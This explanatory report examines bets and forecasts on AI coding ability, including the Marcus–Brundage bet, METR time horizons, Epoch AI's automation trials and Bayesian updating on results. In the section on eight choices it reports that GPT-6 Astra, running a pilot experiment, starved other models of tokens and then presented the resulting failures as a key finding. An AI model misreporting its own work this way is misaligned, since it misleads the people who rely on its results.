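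Results on other programs were less even. Claude Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and tidies Python code, and also did badly on a mathematics package and an email library (Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*). Some of the successes may be partly due to memorisation, because the original programs are public. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of the results, since models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had.

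Ryan Greenblatt tried two even larger projects, each of which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he reports that agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one, they came close to beating a commercial product in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. He spent an hour or two writing instructions at the start, and sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going or clean up their code.

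Greenblatt's explanation is that agents do best when they can check their own work. An agent that writes good tests can try again whenever one fails, as often as its budget allows. That works well for a compiler, because anyone can run the compiled program and check whether it behaves correctly. A non-expert's request for "a booking system for my clinic" gives the agent much less to test against, so it may build the wrong thing without any test failing.

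### Why both sides could claim the task

Brundage could argue that the agents have written what a reasonable person in 2022 would have meant by a 10,000-line program. The compiler is far longer and uses almost no outside code, and no human team would deliver something of that size without bugs either. The bet is also about what AI could do with $1 million, and nobody has spent nearly that much on polishing a 10,000-line program. That money would pay for almost 4,000 attempts at gotree at $251 each.

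Marcus could reply that he wrote "bug-free" and that the compiler has known bugs. He could add that Carlini and Epoch AI gave their agents something much more exact than a description in ordinary language. Carlini's agents had another compiler to compare theirs with, and Epoch AI's agents had the original program.

"Reliably" may be where they differ most. Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that agents could complete half of the software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas and would take a person between a month and several years. He thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter, and expected it to be only hours or days even at the end of the year. A program as large as gotree takes a person weeks, so on his estimates AI can already do the coding task if "reliably" means half the time, but not if it means nine times in ten. Most of this evidence comes from models released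 in the first half of 2026, but the judges will consider models from the end of 2027. Brundage probably has a good chance on this task unless the judges take "bug-free" literally.

Marcus doesn't think AI has come close. He made a one-year version of the bet in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025), forecasting that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he judged that forecast correct, writing that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)". Another review, *2025 in AI predictions*, also graded the forecast correct, although it said AI could perhaps do the reading task.

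In September 2026, Marcus (2026), one of the bettors, put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. That count makes sense if an AI has to avoid nearly every mistake, and Marcus complains in the same article that models still make things up. It is much harder to defend if an AI only has to be as dependable as a competent person, which is how Manifold's creator interprets the coding task.

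Marcus has been more generous about coding agents elsewhere. The title of *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which he published that April, refers to Claude Code. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots.) He stressed that Claude Code was "NOT a pure LLM", because it also contained pattern-matching rules like those in older AI. This may support his view that language models alone aren't enough, but it doesn't help him in the bet, which covers AI systems of any design.

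### Winning the code and losing the bet

Seven of the ten tasks are things that many competent adults or professionals do. Besides coding, they include following a new film or novel, learning a video game, writing obituaries and legal briefs without inventing facts, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help.

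Brundage needs eight tasks to win, so even if AI does all the others, it must also do at least one of the three prize-level tasks: the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. If the judges found all three not quite good enough, he would lose even if AI wrote perfect 10,000-line programs every time. He could also win without the coding task, but only if AI did at least two of the prize-level ones.

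Suppose that AI is certain to do the six easier tasks other than coding, and has the same independent chance of doing each of the hardest three. If it also does the coding task, Brundage needs one of the three, and a 55% chance on each gives him the 91% chance of winning that he needs to break even. If it fails at coding, he needs two of the three, and the chance on each has to be about 81%. Success at coding helps him considerably, but most of the uncertainty is about art and science. The final result will reveal little about coding unless the judges publish a verdict on every task.

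Judges can also differ in how strictly they read the tasks. Marcus and Brundage have already changed the task of converting proofs, but the coding task still has no numerical threshold. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they noted a softer version in which AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers, all of them built on results that already exist in computer-checkable form.

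The number of items a bettor needs to win can matter more than how hard the items are. In 2022 Besiroglu and his co-author Matthew Barnett listed seven milestones and bet that AI would reach no more than one of them by 1 January 2026, so the other side would win if AI reached any two. The table shows the chance that the person betting on fast progress wins if each item has a 50% chance of being reached and the items are independent.

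| Bet | Items needed | Chance of winning if each item has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's offer to Musk | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's offer | 2 of 7 | 94% |
| Marcus and Brundage | 8 of 10 | 5% |

Real milestones aren't independent, because a better model tends to do better at all of them, and this brings the last two figures closer to 50%. It is still risky to bet that no two items on a list will happen, even if most seem unlikely, or that nearly all of them will, even if most seem likely. Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, but gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030.

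### How the seven-milestone bet ended

Barnett and Besiroglu's programming item used APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. A model had to solve more than 80% of the competition-level problems, submitting one program for each, and a program counted only if it passed every test. This wording was much more precise than Marcus's, but the item was still weak because an incorrect program could pass all of a problem's tests. Barnett had missed this when he wrote the terms. The other six milestones were two benchmark scores, an olympiad gold medal, a very large training run, a robot that could do the dishes and a self-driving Tesla that rarely made a serious mistake.

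Two people accepted the offer. By November 2022, seven months after making the offer, Barnett expected to lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, two years before the earlier of the offer's two deadlines. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that he had expected AI to develop more slowly than it did and hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended existing trends, he would have seen that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

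His median date for AI radically changing human life moved only from around 2070 to 2047, because he still saw a wide gap between AI getting high scores and AI changing the economy. One reader thought the loss should have changed his mind more, because he and Besiroglu had offered the bet as a test of the claim that dangerous AI might be three to seven years away.

Other readers doubted that the offer had tested that claim. The person who made the claim had put the chance at more than 30%. For the version of the bet that ran until 2030, Barnett and Besiroglu asked for odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, so anyone who accepted needed to be at least 75% sure that AI would reach two milestones. Someone could believe the 30% claim and still consistently refuse the bet. Barnett answered that the milestones were far easier than AGI, and so should have seemed very likely to anyone who thought AGI might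 be close.

### Paying the winner first

Bets on very advanced AI are also hard to make attractive, because someone who expects AI to transform the world by 2030, or to kill everyone, has little reason to want $1,000 afterwards. One reader of Besiroglu's offer wrote that money is worth nothing to the dead, and that even a survivor would have tied up $3,000 for eight years to gain $1,000. That is a return of under 4% a year. Barnett and Besiroglu had also offered to replace the single bet with a series of two-year contracts to make long bets more attractive.

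Another solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start. Bryan Caplan did this in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world. Caplan paid immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Each man gets the money when he expects to be able to use it.

Greenblatt proposed a bet of this kind about software engineering to someone who doubted that AI would cause explosive economic growth. The sceptic would give him $50,000 upfront. If AI couldn't automate the work of a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031, Greenblatt would pay back $75,000. Otherwise, he would keep the money. They would settle the bet using credible reports from AI companies or tests of the systems on sale. The bet covered the job as engineers did it in 2025, because by 2031 the job might consist only of what AI still couldn't do.

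Greenblatt arrived at $75,000 by adding a fifth to the $50,000 and then five and a half years' interest at 4.5%. At that rate, $50,000 grows to about $64,000 by the deadline. He breaks even when his average repayment is the same amount:

(1 − *p*) × $75,000 = $64,000,

so he gains if he thinks the chance of automation is above about 15%. The stakes are large, but he would be committing himself to much less than Brundage's 91%.

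The sceptic turned it down. The $50,000 was a large part of their savings, and they expected shares to grow by around 10% a year, which would turn it into about $84,000. On that assumption, they would lose by accepting even if they were certain to get the $75,000. A sceptic who pays first must also trust the other person to have the money years later. A more basic problem was that this sceptic agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031. The two disagreed about what would happen to the economy afterwards, which a bet on coding couldn't settle.

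### Conceding before the deadline

Litt, the mathematician who questioned the proof task, has since lost a bet of his own. In March 2025 he bet $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers on its own at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt was to judge the quality. He conceded in August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, saying that it hadn't happened yet but that he expected it to very soon. OpenAI had just announced significant new results on several long-standing problems.

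Conceding early costs a little money. If Litt thought he still had a 5% chance of winning, he gave up 5% of the $1,000 at stake, or $50, on average. In return, everyone learned more than three years before the deadline that he expected to lose. But his concession is evidence about his beliefs and doesn't show that an AI had met the terms. Barnett likewise thought in March 2023 that he was going to lose, not that he had already lost. Fourteen months after Besiroglu also conceded, traders on Manifold still gave an 8% chance that the milestones would turn out in the two men's favour.

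Litt also described a mistake that people could easily make about the 10,000-line task. He had imagined that an AI able to write one paper good enough for the *Annals* could write any paper of that standard. Instead, the models became very good at some kinds of mathematics and stayed weak at others, using enormous knowledge to make up for the human skills they lacked. Agents that can write a C compiler may likewise fail at a duller program of the same length, and Marcus and Brundage's terms don't specify which programs the judges should ask for.

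## Writing terms for "good enough at coding"

Most of the arguments after these bets and forecasts were about what counted as good coding. The table compares the standards.

| Case | What it measured | Who judged | Help allowed | Reliability | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small features (Manifold) | One small change at a time | Grugett, who opened the market | A paragraph of instructions and a few comments | 90%, in under 30 minutes each | Whether the last test was a real feature |
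| Entry-level coder (Manifold) | A new graduate's whole coding loop | vluzko, who opened the market | Talks with managers, tools built by people | As good as an entry-level coder | Whether the NO followed the written terms |
| 2,000-line program (Manifold) | One program from a design document | Zoellner, who opened the market | None after the document | One working program, from any number of attempts | Whether a prompt refined over failed attempts counts |
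| SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest) | Share of 500 Python issues fixed | Automated tests | None | Average over single attempts | Flawed and leaked tasks |
| 90% of code (Amodei) | Share of code that AI writes | Nobody | Not stated | None | Whose code, and which lines |
| Time horizon (Wyeth and Kokotajlo; Cotra) | Length of task, in human working time | METR | None | 50% | None about the winner, but METR ran short of long tasks |
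| Time saved (METR's trial) | Hours developers need with and without AI | The developers' own timing | Full human control | The project's usual review | Whether it applies to newer tools and other programmers |
| 10,000 lines (Marcus and Brundage) | Bug-free programs, plus nine other tasks | A panel both men must agree on | A non-expert's description | "Reliably", with no number | What "bug-free" means |

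A number from a third party can settle a bet quickly, as METR's did for Wyeth. A human judge can assess more of what programmers do, but the loser is more likely to dispute the decision.

### A claim that nobody can settle

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, predicted in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that within a year it would "become undeniable that LLMs write good code". He thought people had been right to call LLM-written code garbage in 2023 and for most of 2024, and could be forgiven for saying so in 2025. Since the release of new models in November and December 2025, he had typed less than a tenth of his code by hand.

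Many programmers would probably agree with Willison by now, but two people who had bet on his prediction couldn't settle it, because he didn't specify whose denial would count and one stubborn person could keep denying it. His explanation also combines two claims. He didn't think anyone could get through the next three months still believing that AI code was all junk and that any decent programmer would write better. A sceptic could easily give up the first belief and keep the second.

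A survey could settle the bet. For example, two people could bet on whether fewer than 10% of 1,000 working programmers will agree that AI writes mostly bad code. But a survey measures opinion, and programmers who fear for their jobs may not judge AI's code reliably.

Willison's prediction about web browsers is much easier to check. He expected someone to build a full browser, mostly with AI, within three years. He chose browsers because they are very complicated but already have large test suites, so an agent can check its own work. Less than three weeks later, one engineer directing one agent had built a basic page renderer of 20,000 lines of code in three days. This led Willison (2026) to raise the prediction to a "production-grade" browser from a small team by 2029. Someone will have to define "production-grade" to check the new prediction.

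### Epoch AI's standard for its employees

An employer could call AI good enough when its work would pass as an employee's. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried this definition by giving AI agents three tasks from his job, counting a task as done only if he would want to use the result. The agents completed none of them. The task that was mostly programming, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at this task on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. Nobody bet against these forecasts, and Ho himself would judge whether AI had succeeded.

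Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. The test, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), covered six models and 11 tasks, from graphic design to building interactive data tools. Each model got roughly the context of a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help. Graders scored each result by the percentage of the requirements for human work it met, and at 100% Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their results if a person had submitted them. Newer models that Hong tested in November didn't meet the standard either.

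A model can have a high average score and still finish few tasks. Suppose each task has 20 requirements and the model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently. It meets all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To finish half its tasks, it would have to meet about 97% of requirements. Real requirements aren't independent, but a bet on the average score and a bet on finished tasks could still have different winners.

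The employee standard favours the sceptic because people don't meet every expectation at the first attempt either. In METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that had already been merged. A fair bet would require grading employees' first drafts in the same way as the model's.

The set of tasks also changes. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for a group that wants to know what AI still can't do, but it can lower the average score that a bet depends on even if the model performs no worse. If 11 tasks average 65% and a twelfth is at 100%, the overall average is 68%. Removing the twelfth task brings it back to 65%.

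### Eight choices

Writing terms for a coding bet requires choices, and nearly all of them help one side. In the invented bet at the start of this report, Ana expects fast progress and Ben doesn't.

A bet on single tasks favours Ana, because somebody has already done the work of dividing the job into pieces and she can push for small ones. Ben does better with a bet on a whole job, because he can keep redefining it as whatever AI can't do yet. That wouldn't necessarily be cheating, since jobs can change this way. Ho expects his own would if AI came up with better podcast questions than Epoch AI's staff, who would then concentrate on asking good follow-ups during the recording. Greenblatt's proposed bet avoided the problem by defining the job as what engineers did in 2025.

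Clear specifications also help Ana. In Epoch AI's October round, the best models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their token budget (the amount of text they could process) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Whoever writes the task descriptions can add hints or leave out things any colleague would know. Ana and Ben can avoid both by using requests exactly as users wrote them.

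They should also draw the requests at random, because selection by difficulty can decide a bet before it starts. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) built *OWE-Bench* from 26 long engineering tasks, chosen from roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. They rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way from the starting solution to the estimated ceiling, and they acknowledge that this rule partly explains the low scores.

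Ana benefits if the bet is scored by automated tests rather than human review, and Ben if it is the other way round. The two methods differed by about 24 points in METR's study. It also matters whether the agent can see the tests, since it can then tune its work to them. Cole and colleagues scored agents on cases the agents could try out and on hidden ones. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower on average, and the agents overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. Some benchmarks try to build a reviewer's standards into the scoring. Cognition's FrontierCode, for example, holds solutions to the standards of a production codebase. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored only 29.3% on FrontierCode's hardest tasks, though this was more than double the score of Claude Opus 4.8.

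Reviewers can also distort a result if they are harsher on work they know comes from a machine. But a trend can still show up under a strict human standard. For the Remote Labor Index, evaluators compare AI's work on freelance projects, mostly outside programming, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects on which the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Ben would have won a bet with a 50% threshold and lost one with a 10% threshold.

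Ana is more likely to win if the bet allows more attempts. On OWE-Bench, Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% over eight attempts per task, but scored 68.3% when only the best attempt at each task counted. With a threshold of 60%, Ana would lose on the average score but win on the best-attempt score. When agents had to choose among their own attempts without seeing the hidden scores, they kept about half of this kind of gain. That would put Fable 5.2 at roughly 61%, so Ana might narrowly win under that rule too.

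Allowing human help again favours her, and the rule on help is the easiest to abuse because a comment can contain most of the solution. Help isn't always enough, though. Ho gave Claude about forty comments on an article over two rounds and still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. A complete ban on help would disadvantage the agent, so one round of comments from a reviewer with no stake in the bet seems a reasonable compromise.

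Generous limits on time and money favour Ana, and they can change which model does best. On OWE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT models did best when time was short, but Fable 5.2 came first at the full limits of 4 to 18 hours. An attempt cost $105 on average with Fable 5.2, $235 with GPT-6 Astra and $1.37 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 12.4%. A cap of $100 would therefore cut off many of Fable 5.2's runs. A company could get around a cap by offering a temporary discount, so the terms should use list prices from a fixed date.

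Ana wants to count models that companies use internally, since these are often ahead of what they sell. But Ben can't test those models, and a company can publish only its successes. If only public models count, Ana and Ben can still disagree about when a model became public, for example whether a preview for a few hundred customers is enough. Requiring a model to have been on general sale for a month would settle most such cases.

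People easily forget to say what happens to a bet if its source changes. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Mantell and Stewart give 169 for the same model on 23 October. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 169, so the model reached it by the second score but not by the first. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November. Terms can name a version and a date, but the source may still close. If it does, cancelling the bet can hurt Ana, for the same reason as in Manifold's market on the best METR horizon, and counting it as a loss for her is worse. Switching to a successor helps whichever side the new tasks happen to suit.

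### An audit of the evidence

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. It covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, such as releases, results and corrections, up to 12 August 2026.

Costa wanted to relate the computing power used to train a model to its METR time horizon, but only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models, and none of the 35 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had a METR horizon.

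The quantitative evidence also came mostly from METR, which produced 52 of the 71 results (73%). This is partly because Costa built the record for an analysis of METR's horizons. But in the bets this report covers, Wyeth and Kokotajlo, Cotra, METR's staff, the expert panel and the traders in two Manifold markets all depended on METR's tasks, so an error in those tasks would affect all of them.

Costa also compared the two versions of METR's suite, using seven models measured on both. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one. An eightfold rise, such as the one from one hour to eight in Wyeth's bet, would therefore become a roughly 12-fold rise on the new suite (2 to the power of 3 × 1.206). This figure is rough because it is based on only seven models. The 95% interval for the 1.206 ratio runs from 1.021 to 1.390, which would put the rise between 8.4-fold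 and 18-fold. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between versions would take about 31 models.

Costa recommends that forecasters who set a date specify the exact model, the software around it, the judge and the budget, and explain how to convert scores if the benchmark changes. They should also include a test of the same method on past data. Few of the forecasts in the table above would meet these requirements.

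### A one-year bet for December 2027

Ana and Ben's original terms left a lot open. Here is a stricter version, which they could sign in December 2026.

| Term | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Maintainers accept a coding agent's changes at least 90% as often as human developers' changes for the same issues. |
| Projects | Ana and Ben each name five active open-source projects when they sign, plus two reserves each. |
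| Issues | Carla draws 200 at random from the bug reports and feature requests that users open in September 2027 and that are still open on 1 October. Before anyone starts work, she replaces duplicates and requests that the maintainers don't want. |
| Agent | On 1 October, Ana names one agent that has been on general sale since 1 September or earlier. She can't change it later. |
| Human group | Carla hires 20 professional developers with at least three years' experience who are new to the projects. Each takes ten issues, works without AI and records the screen. |
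| Limits | Each side submits one change per issue, within eight hours. The agent may spend up to $50 per issue at 1 October list prices. Both sides see the issue, the code, the contributor guide and a copy of the web from 1 October. |
| Review | Two maintainers per project each see one of the two changes for an issue, assigned at random. Carla removes names and puts the descriptions into a common format. Each maintainer comments once, the agent or developer revises once, and the maintainer accepts or rejects. |
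| Threshold | Ana wins if the agent's accepted changes divided by the humans' is 0.90 or more. Otherwise Ben wins. |
| Fallback | If a project drops out, a reserve replaces it. If Carla can't hire the human group, the human rate counts as 68%, from METR's study. If she has no result by 31 December 2027, the latest blind review by METR that compares AI and human changes decides, at the same threshold. If there isn't one, both get their money back. |
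| Judge | Carla, or a deputy named in advance. She answers questions about the terms until 1 July 2027 and publishes every verdict with the result. |
| Stakes | Ana puts up $300, Ben $100. |

The agent has to be on sale before users open most of the issues, so it is very unlikely to have learned the fixes in training. The copy of the web excludes later discussion. Ana has to choose her agent before any results come in, so she can't run six and pick the best.

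Ben gets human review, with no test suite that the agent could be tuned to pass. In return, Ana gets one round of comments and a comparison with real people instead of an ideal employee. If maintainers accept 140 of the 200 human changes, her agent needs 126 accepted, which is 90% of the human total. The 90% is a starting point for negotiation, since a threshold is useful only if Ana and Ben disagree about whether the agent will reach it.

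Two hundred issues are enough to limit the role of luck. Suppose maintainers would accept 70% of human changes in the long run, and that the verdicts are independent. If the agent's true rate is also 70%, Ana wins about 95% of the time. If its true rate is 55%, she wins about 4% of the time, but with only 100 issues she would win about 11%. An agent with a true rate of 63% is right on the threshold, so her chance of winning is close to 50%.

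### What these terms still miss

The test would cost far more than the stakes. At three hours per issue and $100 an hour, the human group costs $60,000. Reviews at 45 minutes each and $150 an hour add $45,000, and the agent adds up to $10,000. Two people betting $400 between them won't pay up to $115,000 to settle it, so they would need a research group to run the study. If the bet became famous, companies would also have a reason to train their agents on the ten named projects.

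Maintainers may recognise the agent's style even without a name on it. Carla could ask them to guess the author after each verdict, which would show how well the blinding worked but wouldn't fix it. The human group may also be hard to recruit, given how many developers turned down METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who accept may be unusual programmers.

The comparison is also with newcomers, so an agent that matches them could still be much worse than someone who has worked on the project for five years, like the developers in METR's first trial. Open-source issues leave out most of what happens inside a company, such as finding out what a customer wants or deciding not to build a feature. The result wouldn't show whether anyone saved time, either.

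Reviewers accept or reject a change on the day they review it, but some faults take months to appear. Rare faults may not appear in the sample at all. If one in 500 of the agent's changes would open a serious security hole, there is a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) that none of the 200 changes in the sample does. Ana could then win on terms that both bettors thought were fair, even though a careful company still wouldn't let the agent change its code unsupervised.

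## How much one year's result says about the trend

Well-written terms settle who wins a bet, but how much the result should change anyone's view of the trend depends on how much the rival views' forecasts for that year differed.

Suppose Ana and Ben bet on the longest 50% time horizon, which is 5 hours when they sign, about the same figure Cotra started from in January 2026. Ana thinks the horizon doubles every 4 months, and Ben thinks it doubles every 7. After a year, Ana's pace gives three doublings, or 40 hours. Ben's gives 12 / 7 = 1.7 doublings, or about 16 hours. Ana wins if the measured horizon is at least 24 hours.

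### Bayes' rule for a bet

Call Ana's pace "fast" and Ben's "slow". If Ana wins, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the fast pace as

P(fast | win) = P(win | fast) × P(fast) / P(win),

and the same formula works for the slow one. Dividing the first by the second removes P(win) and leaves

P(fast | win) / P(slow | win) = (P(fast) / P(slow)) × (P(win | fast) / P(win | slow)).

In words, the odds after the result (posterior odds) equal the odds before it (prior odds) times the likelihood ratio.

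The likelihood ratio depends on how noisy the measurement is. Suppose the natural log of the measured horizon is normally distributed around the log of the predicted one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of measurements then fall within a factor of 1.65 of the prediction. Real errors have been about this large. METR (2026) gives the usual interval as a factor of two each way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.35. The much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to 0.62.

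The 24-hour line is 0.76 standard deviations above Ben's prediction, so Ana has a 22% chance of winning if Ben is right about the pace. It is 1.02 standard deviations below her own prediction, so she has an 85% chance if she is right. If Ana wins, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.22, or about 3.8, and someone who thought the two paces equally likely should give the fast one a 79% probability. If she loses, the ratio is 0.15 / 0.78, and the same person should give it about 17%.

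With a standard deviation of 0.35, the 79% becomes 87%, and with 0.62 it becomes 75%. The reader's starting view matters more than the standard deviation. A reader who gave the fast pace a 20% chance beforehand should raise that to 49% after Ana's win, and one who gave it 80% should raise it to 94%. Even though both update correctly, the gap between them only narrows from 60 points to 45.

### Where to draw the line

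The same two predictions give very different updates if Ana and Ben bet on another number.

| Line | Chance of passing if slow | Chance of passing if fast | Even prior after a pass | Even prior after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 84% | 99.7% | 54% | 2% |
| 24 hours | 22% | 85% | 79% | 17% |
| 40 hours | 4% | 50% | 93% | 34% |
| 60 hours | 0.5% | 21% | 98% | 44% |

If Ana wins a bet with the line at 10 hours, an even prior on whose pace is right moves only to 54% in her favour, because Ben also expected the horizon to pass 10 hours. A miss would be strong evidence against her view, but even on Ben's pace it happens only about one time in six. With the line at 60 hours, a win would be strong evidence for Ana's view, but it is unlikely even on her pace. The line is best placed near the midpoint of the two predictions on a logarithmic scale, about 26 hours, where the result favours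 the correct pace 81% of the time.

Even at fair odds, a bet with a badly placed line provides little evidence about the trend. Ana could offer Ben odds on a 10-hour line that let both expect a profit, but her win would still be weak evidence for the pace she predicts.

The 8-hour line in Wyeth and Kokotajlo's bet made a win for Kokotajlo stronger evidence than a win for Wyeth would have been. METR's old trend predicted about 8 hours by the deadline, so a model had roughly a 50% chance of passing if the trend held. If progress had plateaued at 3 hours, with the same noise, the chance would have been only about 2.5%. Kokotajlo's win was therefore about 20 times as likely on the trend as on that plateau, before allowing for the extra chances that several models gave him. A win for Wyeth would have been only about twice as likely on the plateau as on the trend.

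### What the measured value adds

A yes or no treats 25 hours and 60 hours as the same result. If Ana and Ben also write down the measured horizon *x*, in hours, they can compare how likely each pace was to produce that exact value. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio works out as

(*x* / 25.6)^3.6,

where 25.6 is the midpoint between the predictions. The exponent is the distance between them in natural logs (0.89) divided by the square of the standard deviation (0.25).

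| Measured horizon | Fast pace, from the yes or no alone | Fast pace, from the value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 17% | 16% |
| 23 hours | 17% | 41% |
| 25 hours | 79% | 48% |
| 40 hours | 79% | 83% |
| 60 hours | 79% | 95% |

At 25 hours Ana wins the bet, even though that measurement is slightly better evidence for Ben's pace. At 23 hours Ben would win instead, but the two-hour difference should barely change anyone's view of the trend.

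Completely settling a question with even odds takes one bit of information. On average, a yes-or-no result provides about 0.30 bits with a threshold of 24 hours and less than 0.08 with a threshold of 10 hours. The measured value provides about 0.41. Recording the value therefore provides modestly more information than a well-placed threshold and much more than a badly placed one.

The record reported in November 2026, which Faisal put at about a working week, can serve as *x*. If a working week means 40 hours, the result raises a prior of 50% to 83%. But if METR's new tasks make every horizon look 1.5 times as long as the old ones would, the comparable figure is about 27 hours, and the probability rises only to 54%.

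### A stall that comes later

Under both hypotheses so far, growth continues forever. Many sceptics instead expect fast growth now, followed by a stall. The third hypothesis is therefore that the horizon doubles every 4 months for two years and then stops growing.

| | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 16 hours | 54 hours | 177 hours |
| Fast | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
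| Fast, then a stall | 40 hours | 320 hours | 320 hours |

The last two hypotheses predict the same first year, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 whatever the result. Ana's win makes both more probable, including the stall. Someone who began with 50% on slow growth and 25% on each of the other two should end with 21% on slow growth and about 40% on each of them. If a sceptic said before the result that they expected a stall in year three, the result doesn't count against their view.

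A bet on year three could distinguish between the two. If the threshold were 905 hours, midway between 320 and 2,560 on a logarithmic scale, a result above it would favour continued growth by about 50 to 1. To settle the bet, METR would need tasks that take a person more than five months of full-time work.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's own data to argue that growth is levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, fell on 6 June 2025. If the curve is right, growth was already slowing eight months before the paper appeared.

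An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the ceiling should be roughly four. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours in December, but that model wasn't among the 15, and its wide interval included four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results eleven days after the date on the paper, was much harder to reconcile with the curve because the lower bound of its corrected interval was 5.3 hours.

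The S-curve had fitted the old data with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR's interval for GPT-5 alone ran from about one hour to nearly five hours, so a fit to within 5 minutes probably followed the noise as well as the trend. METR had also fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight at four minutes as at four hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

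Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The first levels off while the second is still rising, so their product can look exponential for years. Ge and colleagues put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026, and think growth would need another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning to continue after that. This model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, so no bet that ended before then could have distinguished between them. This is a real case of the third hypothesis.

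Both projections turned out too low. At one doubling every seven months, the 2.9 hours of November 2025 would have become about 6 hours by July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. The November figure of a working week is also evidence against the paper's summer date for the slowdown, though a later slowdown is still possible. A later version of the paper has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although the aim stated in its abstract is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

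METR replies on its results page that early data can't determine a ceiling. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The algebra supports this. If uninterrupted growth would give a horizon of *E* and the ceiling is *C*, the S-curve gives *C* × *E* / (*C* + *E*). With a ceiling of 400 hours, the S-curve is at 36 hours when the exponential is at 40, a gap too small for any of METR's measurements to detect. Even at the inflection point, the S-curve is at 200 hours and the exponential at 400, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. The same argument limits what METR can claim from a year of exponential growth, since someone who believes in a high ceiling would also expect to see it.

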